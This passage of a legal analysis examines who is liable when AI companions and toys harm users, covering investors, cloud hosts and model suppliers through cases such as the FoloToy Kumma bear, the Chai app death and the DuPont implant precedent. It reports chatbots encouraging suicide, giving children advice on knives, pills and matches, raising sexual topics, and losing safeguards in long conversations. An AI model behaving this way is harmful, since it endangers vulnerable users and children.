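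That is reassuring for a typical venture fund, because startups often have several investors on the board and none of them controls it alone. But the Napster and Veoh cases are imperfect guides to claims over a death, because copyright owners have two advantages that a family suing a persona app's investor lacks. First, under copyright's doctrine of vicarious liability, a defendant can be liable if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profited directly from it, even without knowing about it. Ordinary tort law applies vicarious liability mainly to employers and others whose agents act for them. Second, copyright owners can claim a fixed sum for each work without proving how much money they lost.

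### What a cloud provider must know or intend

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It found that the companies had treated the group like any other user, and that failing to remove it was not the "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack that aiding and abetting requires.

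The justices did not require a helper to share the wrongdoer's exact purpose. They relied on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar's partner kept the books and handled the proceeds of his thefts for years. She was liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, though she had not known about it, because her help was so extensive and clearly connected to his crimes. A claimant needs to prove less about the helper's knowledge of a particular wrong when the help is more direct and sustained. The Court also left room for claims against a provider that offers routine services in an unusual way.

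The Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a copyright case about an internet provider. Record companies had notified Cox about subscribers who repeatedly shared music illegally, and Cox had kept serving many of them. The justices reversed a billion-dollar verdict (Frankfurt Kurnit, *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, 2026). A provider is now liable for contributing to a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, but not by showing only that the provider knew about infringement and failed to stop it.

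Microsoft has already used the decision to defend its role as OpenAI's investor and host. A group of authors alleged that it had contributed to copyright infringement by investing billions in OpenAI and building a "bespoke" supercomputer for it. In a September brief, Microsoft (2026) replied that it had tailored the system to training language models, not to infringement. The same machines could train a model on licensed books or on works whose copyright had expired. Microsoft argued that customising a service for a customer differs from designing it for the customer's wrongdoing.

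This is an advocate's argument, but the distinction is sound. A cloud provider could also use the distinction to challenge Judge Conway's reasoning in *Garcia*, which came ten months before *Cox* and relied on services being "catered to fit" the customer.

In August 2026, in the same copyright litigation, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let *The New York Times* and other papers add new theories against Microsoft after *Cox* had ruled out their original claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He found that they could have raised those theories earlier, and that adding them now would mean reopening discovery on Microsoft's intent. The ruling helps Microsoft less than it seems to, because he did not decide whether the company had tailored its services to infringement.

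*Cox* and *Taamneh* strongly support a host that offers the same service to everyone, but neither controls a claim under state tort law, because *Cox* concerns copyright and *Taamneh* a federal statute. A state court can still hold a defendant liable if it knew about a wrong and substantially assisted it, without proof that it wanted the harm. Negligence requires neither knowledge nor intent, although a host has a good argument that it owes no duty to supervise its customers' users. If judges adopted the *Cox* rule for these claims, cloud providers would be nearly immune, because a persona app has many harmless uses and hardly any host would intend a user's death.

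### Four roles, four levels of exposure

A passive fund that buys a small stake, reads quarterly accounts and votes at shareholder meetings faces little risk from an injury claim. Investing in a risky business is not a legal wrong, even if the fund knew that companion chatbots were risky in general. The fund can lose its stake, but its other assets are safe unless it received a payment that left the company insolvent. Creditors may sometimes recover such a payment, as they might try to do with Character.AI's 2024 buyout.

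An investor that appoints a director takes on somewhat more risk, but most of it falls on the director personally. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman had warned her housing association about poor lighting and installed her own lights. The board ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the individual directors for their own negligence. A director of a persona app company who votes to remove a crisis alert, knowing it has been identifying suicidal users, could face a similar claim.

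The fund that appointed the director is usually safer from liability than the director. Under *Bestfoods*, courts presume that someone who holds positions at both a parent company and its subsidiary acts for the subsidiary when making its decisions, and a fund could ask for the same presumption. A claimant might overcome it with messages in which the fund told its director how to vote. The director may have less insurance protection than expected, because directors' liability policies usually exclude bodily injury.

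An investor that approves releases is more exposed to liability because it has taken on a safety task. Under the American rule of negligent undertaking, a firm that agrees to perform a service for another, and should recognise that the service is needed to protect third parties, can be liable to them if it does the work carelessly. Its carelessness must also have increased the danger, or it must have taken over the other firm's duty, or someone must have relied on its work.

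In 1998, two state supreme courts reached opposite results on similar claims against Dow Chemical, which owned half of Dow Corning, a bankrupt maker of silicone breast implants. Women who blamed the implants for their illnesses sued Dow Chemical over research it had done for Dow Corning on the safety of silicone. In *Artiglio v. Corning*, the California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because its general research, much of it done decades earlier, was too remote from the implants. In *Dow Chemical v. Mahlum*, the Nevada Supreme Court upheld about $4 million in compensation but threw out the punitive damages.

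*Artiglio* binds the court that will hear the Adams case, and Microsoft will probably rely on it. But approving the release of a specific model is much more closely connected to the harm than the general chemical research in *Artiglio* was. The estate may find it hardest to prove that the approval made a difference. If OpenAI could have launched GPT-4o over Microsoft's objection, or if another month of testing would not have exposed the problem, then the approval did not cause the harm, even if it was careless.

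Even if the estate wins on liability, it might not collect much money from Microsoft. Suppose a jury values the estate's non-economic losses at $10 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to Soelberg, 30 percent to OpenAI and 10 percent to Microsoft. On a negligence claim in California, Microsoft would owe only its own 10 percent share, or $1 million. If the court treated Microsoft and OpenAI as part of one chain of distribution for a defective product, the estate could probably collect their combined $4 million from either company. The estate therefore has a strong reason to argue that Microsoft helped bring ChatGPT to market. The difference matters less while OpenAI can pay its own share, and much more when the app builder is a small company.

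Liability could discourage firms from looking for dangers, as with Google's research on LaMDA. Microsoft could have avoided the accusation by never joining a safety board. Courts could reduce this effect by requiring proof that an investor approved a release despite knowing about a specific failure, such as skipped tests. Missing a danger in an honest review would then not be enough to make an investor liable.

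A cloud provider that knows of a specific harm is the hardest case, because it may have no connection to the app beyond hosting it. Suppose a mother sends the provider chat logs in which a companion urges her son to kill himself, and the provider's safety team confirms that the app keeps doing this to other children. If the provider does nothing, it can cite *Taamneh* and argue that it runs the same machines for everyone, and that failing to cut off a customer is not participation in the customer's wrong. The mother can answer that the provider now knows exactly what its computers are helping to do. Under the Florida banking cases that Conway applied, such knowledge supports a claim if the assistance is substantial.

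The provider's liability could depend on what it does next. If it tells the app builder to fix the fault within days or lose its account, it has a good defence even if another child is hurt in the meantime. If it waives its own safety rules to keep a valuable customer, it is no longer treating that customer like everyone else, and the mother can use the waiver as evidence of a deliberate choice.

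## The FoloToy bear and the Chai app: model suppliers with no stake in the product

In November 2025, a consumer group published its tests of a dangerous talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI cut off the toymaker within days. In 2023, a Belgian man died after weeks of conversation with a character on an app called Chai, which used a modified copy of a language model from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI could not cut off the app because it had put the model online for anyone to download.

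Nothing public suggests that either supplier owned part of the product, lent it staff or approved its release. Most of the arguments claimants have used against Google and Microsoft therefore don't apply. A claim would have to rest on the model itself and on whatever control the supplier kept over it.

### What the bear told its testers

Kumma is a $99 plush bear with a speaker zipped inside, made by Singapore-based FoloToy. It sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a U.S. PIRG Education Fund report, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, three of which worked well enough to test in full.

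Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could pick another model on a web page. With GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject, but it became far less restrained in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. When a tester mentioned "kink", Kumma described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions, it raised new sexual topics without prompting.

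The testers were adults, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions the same way. They do not describe any case of the bear harming a child.

Kumma gave its most detailed dangerous answer, a step-by-step explanation of how to light a match, after the testers had switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Press coverage tended not to make this clear. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) mentions the advice on matches as a reason OpenAI acted against FoloToy. In a lawsuit over a burned child, the family would have to establish which model the bear was using that day.

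The other two toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio, refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may also have used an OpenAI model, although Murray and colleagues could not establish which model it used. If it did, the toymakers' own safeguards probably explain much of the difference between the rocket and the bear.

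### The suspension and the bear's return

OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies". FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and announced a safety audit. According to AFP, FoloToy soon stated on its website that the bear ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

The audit took a week. When sales resumed, FoloToy's web page offered customers two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored access. In December, PIRG found that the bear no longer taught children about matches or kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

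In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore points out in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have been lying about the model or may have opened an account under another name. It could also have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which a suspension would not block.

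Opening a second account would not have been hard. When PIRG tried signing up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

Since then, politicians and shops have put pressure mainly on the toymakers. Two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mattel and other toy companies, Senator Tammy Duckworth's office announced in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026). Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that on 3 December 2026 Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing stricter checks.

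Some toymakers are hard to identify. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a BBC test in November of a plush toy for three-year-olds. The toy answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm, and nobody could discover who made it. If such a toy injured a child, the shop and the model supplier might be the only firms the family could sue. The supplier might have only an email address and a card number for the toymaker.

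### Chai and a model anyone could download

The Belgian man was in his thirties, had two young children and had become extremely anxious about the environment. He talked for several weeks with a Chai character called Eliza. "Without these conversations with the chatbot, my husband would still be here," his widow said, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023). The reference to ChatGPT in the headline is wrong, since the article identifies the model as EleutherAI's GPT-J.

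According to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), the widow gave the newspaper La Libre chat logs in which, she said, the character encouraged her husband to kill himself. No court has examined the logs or decided what part the conversations played in his death.

EleutherAI had released GPT-J in 2021. It had trained the model to continue all kinds of text, mostly from the internet, but not to be a companion. Chai Research, the company behind the app, fine-tuned the model, changing its parameters by training it further on examples the company chose. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Vice that it "wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model". In the same statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said that the optimisation "towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

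Chai said it had added a crisis feature, but Vice's reporters still obtained suicide methods from the app with very little prompting. A Belgian newspaper also tested Chai. Its article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a character telling the tester to go ahead if he wanted to die. The app didn't raise an alarm or suggest a helpline, but it pressed him to subscribe for 14 euros a month.

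No lawsuit against Chai Research or EleutherAI over the death seems to have become public. The widow had evidence that most claimants would want, including the logs and a co-founder's statement about who had shaped the character. But Chai had only a handful of employees in 2023, and EleutherAI was a research group that released its work for free, so even a successful claim might have brought her little money.

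### What each supplier could still change

Kumma's behaviour changed between November and December 2025 without any physical change to the bears already sold. FoloToy said it had deployed new safety rules through its cloud system, and the model behind the toy had apparently changed too. Remote changes can also make an online product worse. The summary of Pendley's (2026) commentary, *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, includes the warning, "The bear you buy in November may change by February."

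EleutherAI could not correct Chai's copy of GPT-J. It could influence the model only before release, when it chose the training text and decided what to tell people about the model. In the model card, a description published with GPT-J, EleutherAI warned against deploying the model without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and against using it unmodified to talk to people.

Open weights can help a claimant show whether the dangerous replies came from EleutherAI's training or Chai's. The GPT-J file from 2021 still exists unchanged, so an expert could send the same messages to it and, if Chai kept its version, to the model the dead man used. With a model available only online, the supplier may be the only one able to run the old version, and may have withdrawn it.

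A supplier can cut off a customer, but that only stops the supplier's own model from being used in the toy. FoloToy had another model running within days. If a family argued that OpenAI should have suspended FoloToy sooner, OpenAI could reply that the bear would have kept talking anyway. That would be a decent answer to a claim about the bear in general, but a poor one if the claim concerned particular words that GPT-4o produced, since a different model might have refused.

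OpenAI once had more control over applications built on its models. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that developers had to submit their applications for review and, until October 2022, wait for approval. In November 2022 the company stopped requiring them to register and began to rely on automated and manual monitoring. Since 20 November 2026, firms have needed OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models, but not to build a model into an application such as a talking bear.

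### Does the power to stop a customer create a duty to use it?

American law does not generally require a firm to control another firm, even when it could. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that setting detailed standards for its outlets does not by itself make a franchisor responsible for how a franchisee's supervisor treats staff. A model supplier's usage rules resemble those standards.

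*Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002) is closer still. A crane operator died because of a dangerous practice that the state highway agency knew about and had the authority to stop. The same court held that the agency was not liable merely for failing to use this authority. It would have been liable only if the way it used its control had contributed to the accident. However, the judges relied partly on the fact that injured workers have compensation insurance, which children harmed by toys don't have. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court likewise found no established duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a communication service for illegal ends.

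A family could answer that all of these defendants had failed to stop somebody else, whereas OpenAI's model generated the sentences Kumma spoke, and OpenAI supplied each new reply. The better comparison may then be negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for handing a dangerous thing to someone they know is likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk friend. After PIRG's report, OpenAI knew what its model was generating for the bear, so this argument would have been strong if OpenAI had kept supplying the replies unchanged.

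For the period before PIRG's report, the argument depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known. OpenAI says it runs classifiers, automated filters that look for signs of harm to minors. PIRG's long conversations with GPT-4o presumably passed through OpenAI's servers, so either the classifiers missed them or they flagged them and nobody acted before publication. The public doesn't know which. In a lawsuit, a miss would raise the question of whether the monitoring was good enough, while a flag would give the family evidence of actual knowledge.

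Monitoring can therefore give claimants material to use against a supplier, as Google's research on LaMDA did. The same problem arose in the 1990s, when a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. CompuServe, which did not screen its boards, had escaped liability in an earlier case. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that services would not face liability for trying to moderate.

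A supplier may be unable to review past conversations with small children. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells developers not to process the personal data of children under 13 unless they first set up zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store the requests and replies. This protects children's privacy, but it also means the supplier has the least complete record of conversations with the youngest users, who are the least able to report a problem. Software may still be able to score each message as it passes, but an investigator could not review a month of messages afterward.

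Courts could limit the damage by tying a supplier's duty to outside warnings. A supplier that receives a credible report, with transcripts, about a particular product would have to investigate and, if necessary, restrict the account. It would gain nothing by refusing to monitor, because the warning would arrive anyway. But the first child to be hurt would usually have no claim against the supplier.

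A broader duty to monitor with reasonable care would cover that child. It would also push suppliers to inspect children's private conversations, and it could encourage firms to release open-weight models to avoid the duty. A narrow duty triggered by specific warnings seems easier to defend, perhaps with a requirement that suppliers ask new customers whether they are building for children. Anthropic asks this on its sign-up page, and suppliers could use the answers to decide which accounts need more attention.

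### What the contracts shift, and between whom

OpenAI's current policies prohibit customers from exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content and from offering underage sexual role-play. They contain no separate rule about companions. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect users "or anyone else", and a claimant could cite that right as evidence of control. OpenAI lets toymakers build its models into products for children under 13, who aren't allowed to use ChatGPT.

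Its competitors' rules vary, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of a March 2026 NBC News report. Google bars customers from using its models in services aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, yet PIRG found five toys that claimed to use Google's systems. Anthropic requires age-appropriate safeguards and disclosure that the product uses AI, but it did not show its extra guidelines on minors to developers who signed up as individuals rather than organisations. xAI's consumer terms ban children under 13, but its business terms had no equivalent wording.

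Besides these rules on conduct, OpenAI's terms include clauses that decide who pays. The May 2025 version of its standard business contract makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's application, including legal costs. In return, OpenAI indemnifies the customer only against claims of intellectual property infringement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend that promise to the model's output, with exceptions such as a customer's failure to use the safety features provided. Neither document indemnifies a toymaker if the output injures a child.

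The contract also caps what each side can owe the other at twelve months of fees. The cap does not apply to indemnities, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Suppose a toymaker pays OpenAI 60,000 dollars a year, and a family wins 10 million dollars against both companies. Because indemnities are uncapped, OpenAI could ask the toymaker to reimburse everything OpenAI had paid the family. If the toymaker paid instead and sued OpenAI for supplying a model that did not perform as documented, it could normally recover no more than 60,000 dollars.

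OpenAI might have trouble enforcing the indemnity in full, because many American courts will not read such a clause as covering the indemnified firm's own negligence unless the wording is very clear. The contract also gives the indemnifying party sole control of the defence, so a small toymaker in Singapore would run OpenAI's defence in a case about a child's death. OpenAI might well prefer to pay its own lawyers.

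The licence for an open-weight model is much simpler. EleutherAI released GPT-J under Apache 2.0, a standard free-software licence that permits almost any use, including in companions and toys, and has no rule on minors. The publisher gives no warranty and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows, but users give no general indemnity. Character.AI considered Meta's Llama 3.1 models when it moved towards adapted open-weight models. Meta's licence for these is more demanding, requiring users to avoid a list of prohibited uses and to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

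None of these clauses binds a child who talks to the bear, because neither the child nor the parents made any agreement with OpenAI about FoloToy's account. The family can sue and collect from whichever firm is liable under tort law, and the firms can argue afterwards about who reimburses whom. A toymaker may ask parents to accept its own terms when they set up the toy, but that is a separate contract, and courts are often reluctant to let a parent sign away a child's injury claim in advance.

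The wording can still matter as evidence. OpenAI could show a jury that it had told FoloToy to keep minors safe and made FoloToy responsible for checking the output. The family could reply that OpenAI knew some of its customers made toys but had not asked which ones.

### The component-part rule applied to the bear and the app

A claim over Kumma looks more promising on the rule's first ground, a defect in the part itself, than on the second, substantial participation in integrating it. Murray and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The bear failed in that way three months later, and a family could argue that this was a known flaw in the component.

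OpenAI would say that a general-purpose model has to be able to discuss sex with adults, and that FoloToy chose to put it inside a teddy bear. OpenAI had disclosed the weakness, and if Curio's rocket used an OpenAI model, that would be evidence that a toymaker could work around it. This defence is good for the sexual content, which would be unremarkable between adults. It is weaker if FoloToy had clearly instructed the model to speak to young children and the model gradually stopped doing so, because following the customer's instructions is part of what the supplier sells.

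The second ground looks weak. FoloToy apparently picked GPT-4o from a menu, as any customer could, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI's engineers worked on the bear. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway relied on the allegation that Character.AI could not exist as a product without Google's chips, but Kumma could run on Mistral's model and was soon running on Coze. A toy that OpenAI designed with a toymaker would be different, and the partnership it announced with Mattel in 2025 could produce one.

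A Belgian court would not have applied this American rule to Chai, but the facts are a useful test of it. EleutherAI did not help design the app, so the second ground does not apply. As for the first ground, GPT-J could produce harmful text, but EleutherAI had warned against using it unmodified with the public, and Chai had then retrained it to be more emotional. Makers are not usually liable for a danger that a later owner introduces by altering the product. Strict liability is also meant for commercial sellers, and EleutherAI gave GPT-J away. The European Union's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

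Chai is an easy case because GPT-J was so unfinished. Publishers now release open-weight models already trained to chat, refuse requests and play characters. If an app builder adds only a character description, nearly all of the model's behaviour is still the publisher's work, and the argument that somebody else altered it is weak. Publishers can also supply safety tools. OpenAI publishes teen safety policies for developers, but it can't make anyone who has downloaded a model use them.

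A rule for open weights would therefore have to judge the publisher on what it did before release: how it tested the model, what dangers it disclosed, and whether it promoted the model for a use it knew to be unsafe. The publisher has reason to take more care at that stage because it loses control of the model afterwards. But that loss of control doesn't justify holding it responsible for whatever strangers later train the model to do, since no amount of testing could have revealed that.

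### Snap's My AI

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, launched the chatbot My AI in 2023 on an OpenAI model and later also used Google's Gemini. Many of the people it offered the chatbot to were teenagers. Three public authorities took action over My AI, all against Snap alone.

Britain's data protection regulator issued a preliminary notice in October 2023 over Snap's assessment of the risks to children's privacy, and closed the matter in May 2024 after Snap carried out a fuller assessment. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI's alleged risks to young users to the Justice Department. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, alleging among other things that My AI had advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. OpenAI and Google are not defendants in Utah's case, even though their models presumably generated such replies.

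An injured user could still pursue the suppliers. Authorities that enforce privacy and consumer protection law look first at the company that handled the data and made promises to the public, and they don't need a defendant who can compensate a family. Snap is also a large company with substantial assets, so even a private claimant would have less reason to pursue the harder case against its suppliers. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's standard contract would be worth most when it comes from a customer like Snap, which can pay and which claimants would probably sue first anyway.

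## DuPont and the jaw implants: a supplier precedent and its effect on supply

In the 1990s the American chemical company DuPont was in much the same position as a model supplier with no stake in the finished product. It had sold Teflon to Vitek, a small firm that made jaw implants from it. The implants broke up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont. The courts sided with DuPont, but the suits cost it so much that it stopped selling material for permanent implants. Other suppliers withdrew too.

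### A few cents of Teflon in each implant

Charles Homsy, a former DuPont research engineer according to *Rynders v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Company*, invented a spongy material called Proplast at a Houston hospital in the late 1960s. He made it by heating and pressing Teflon resin with carbon and solvents, and he intended body tissue to grow into it and hold an implant in place. In 1969 he founded Vitek, which made jaw implants by moulding Proplast and covering one side with a Teflon film to protect it from wear. Judge Bowman (1996) wrote in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* that DuPont's materials were worth a few cents in an implant that sold for at least $50.

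In March 1967 DuPont warned Homsy's hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the necessary long-term studies. It added that, according to published reports, pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. At DuPont's request, the hospital signed a disclaimer a week later. Homsy replied that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that later work had solved the problems. DuPont then agreed to supply him. In 1977 it sent Vitek a policy statement saying that medical users must "accept full responsibility for all consequences", and Homsy signed it.

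For some years Homsy seemed to be right. Two Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees accepted that long-term trials had established Proplast's safety, and in 1983 the FDA authorised the jaw implant. But by the late 1980s the film was wearing into particles, and patients were losing bone around the joint. DuPont stopped filling Vitek's orders in November 1989. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and the FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991.

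Patients then sued DuPont. It faced 651 suits in 41 states over less than $100 worth of Teflon, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill to protect suppliers. The economists Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 1,605 claimants, including spouses, and put DuPont's total revenue from the jaw implants at a few thousand dollars. Both revenue figures may be right, because at five cents an implant, the Teflon in the claimants' own jaws would have cost about $80.

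The committee's report puts DuPont's legal costs at "several million dollars", while Galasso and Luo put them at more than $40 million over ten years. By either estimate, DuPont spent far more on its defence than it had earned from the implants.

DuPont lost at least one jury trial. The Gray Sheet's *DuPont* reports that jurors in Oregon awarded $468,000 to a patient, Judy Hoyt, because DuPont had failed to warn consumers. DuPont said courts had by then dismissed 71 other cases. An Oregon appeal court sided with DuPont in 1995, and Bowman's court ended about 280 federal suits in the company's favour by upholding a ruling that no trial was necessary. The House committee found no final judgment anywhere that held a supplier of implant materials liable.

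### Why the courts protected DuPont

Bowman relied on the component-part rule and saw no reason to treat a raw material differently from a manufactured part. Teflon film had many safe uses, from pipe insulation to solar collectors, and Vitek had chosen to use it in a jaw implant, where it could not last. Bowman quoted another appeals court's statement that "If Du Pont had designed Teflon otherwise, it would not have been Teflon," and concluded that the defect was in the implant's design.

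The patients argued that DuPont could foresee this use and even knew of it. Bowman considered that irrelevant, because otherwise a supplier would have to second-guess every customer's product. DuPont could have been liable if it had designed its film specially for implants or controlled the implants' design, but it did neither.

One of the three judges dissented. He pointed to evidence that DuPont knew Teflon could disintegrate in load-bearing implants regardless of their design. A chemist who had worked at DuPont for over 30 years had testified that Teflon fragments under constant pressure from sharp edges. The judge wanted a jury to decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell, or at least warned Vitek adequately. His argument about warnings is weak, because DuPont had told Homsy about these studies. He had a better argument for refusing to sell, since a supplier that believes its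 own warning has some reason not to fill the order. But the FDA's advisers had agreed with Homsy, so DuPont could reasonably have doubted its own view by the early 1980s.

California courts developed a more specific version of the protection, known as the bulk-supplier defence. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a suit over silicone in breast implants and a different case from the *Artiglio* decision on Dow Chemical, the Court of Appeal held that a raw material supplier owes no duty of care to consumers of the finished product if it meets four conditions:

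- the material is not inherently dangerous;
- the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer;
- the buyer substantially changes it while making the finished product;
- the supplier has only a limited role in creating that product.

General Electric met them even though it knew how its customer was using the silicone.

A third protection, the sophisticated-intermediary defence, can help even a supplier of something dangerous. A supplier normally has to warn everyone its product might foreseeably hurt, but under this defence it can sometimes rely on an informed buyer to pass the warning on.

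### Two limits from 2016

The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) shows how hard it can be to establish that defence. William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver in the 1970s and developed a fatal cancer decades later. The pipe came from Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Special Electric had brokered sales to Johns-Manville of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos. Jurors put 49 percent of the fault on Johns-Manville and 18 percent on Special Electric. Special Electric had argued that it need not warn a buyer that already knew the dangers, and the trial judge threw out the verdict against it.

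The justices restored the verdict. They held that a supplier must prove that it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was expert enough to be aware of the specific danger. The supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product. Special Electric failed to meet this second requirement, as HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* explains. The justices adopted the defence unanimously but split five to two on how to apply it, according to Appellate Strategist's *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (2016).

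Whether a supplier reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself. The court noted that a manufacturer might keep quiet about a danger if a warning would make its product less attractive. Juries usually decide these questions, so a supplier using this defence may still have to pay for a trial. In that respect, the defence is less useful than the rule that let DuPont win without one.

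A month later, the California Supreme Court limited the component-part rule in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016). Flavio Ramos, who had worked in metal foundries for decades, blamed his lung disease on fumes from molten metal and on dust from plaster, sand and limestone. He sued the firms that supplied these materials to his employer. A trial judge dismissed the case under the component-part rule.

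The justices unanimously agreed with an appeal court that this was a mistake. The rule covers injuries from a finished product, whereas Ramos alleged that the supplied materials had hurt him directly while he was using them as the suppliers intended. The decision let his claim proceed, but he still had to prove a defect or a failure to warn.

### Suppliers leave, and Congress responds

Since the 1950s, DuPont's policy had been to sell to implant makers while warning them that it did not make its materials for medical use. It now refused to supply materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying them in 1992. Galasso and Luo cite a survey for a device makers' trade association in which about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant manufacturers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that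 the buyer had the insurance or assets to honour them.

Leaving the implant market cost the suppliers almost nothing. The House committee said permanent implants used about 0.002 percent as much polyester yarn as other markets. But more than seven million patients a year relied on implants such as pacemakers, heart valves and artificial joints, according to a summary of the proposed law in the Congressional Record (1998).

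Five Democrats on the committee disputed that there was a shortage. They cited research by U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, which found that several manufacturers still offered almost every implant said to be at risk. But manufacturers had been stockpiling materials and could have kept selling implants for some time after their suppliers left, which weakens this evidence. The Democrats' stronger argument was that implant makers could indemnify their suppliers or add them to their own insurance policies. Some already did, though an indemnity from a company like Vitek would have been worthless by 1990.

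President Clinton signed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act on 13 August 1998. In his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (Clinton, 1998), he said that suppliers had never been found liable but feared the cost of defending themselves. The Act protects suppliers of raw materials and components from claims over harm caused by an implant, with three main exceptions. A supplier can still be liable if it also made the implant, if it sold the finished implant, or if its material failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications and this caused the harm. The Act does not cover claims about silicone in breast implants.

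Congress also partly addressed the problem of judgment-proof manufacturers. If an implant's manufacturer or seller cannot pay, a court can hold a supplier liable in its place when the two companies are under common ownership or control. A customer's bankruptcy alone does not make an unrelated supplier liable.

The main benefit to suppliers is a procedural right to ask a judge to dismiss them at the start of a case, before the claimant has had much access to their documents. The judge can bring a supplier back within 90 days of a final judgment against the manufacturer if the trial evidence indicates that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm and the claimant is unlikely to collect in full from the others. The committee's majority intended this for "extreme, unusual cases".

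The dissenting Democrats objected that injured people would lose access to a supplier's records and so might never learn what it had known. Bankruptcy makes this problem worse, because a patient can bring the supplier back into the case only after a final judgment against the manufacturer, which the automatic stay can prevent. The patient could therefore lose that chance just when the manufacturer has no money.

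### The effect on new implants

Galasso and Luo used patents to measure how the lawsuits affected innovation. They took 46,645 medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995 from the US patent office's records, divided into almost 2,700 narrow technical categories. They wrote a program to search the patents for words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis", and counted a category as implants if at least 80 percent of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears and lawsuits against the manufacturers could have reduced research on them directly.

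They then compared the change in implant patents after Vitek's bankruptcy with the change in patents for other medical devices. If implants had kept pace, each implant category would have averaged 1.54 patents a year from 1990 to 1995. The actual average was about 0.56 lower, a difference of 36 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap then widened over time to almost 0.9 patents a year in 1995.

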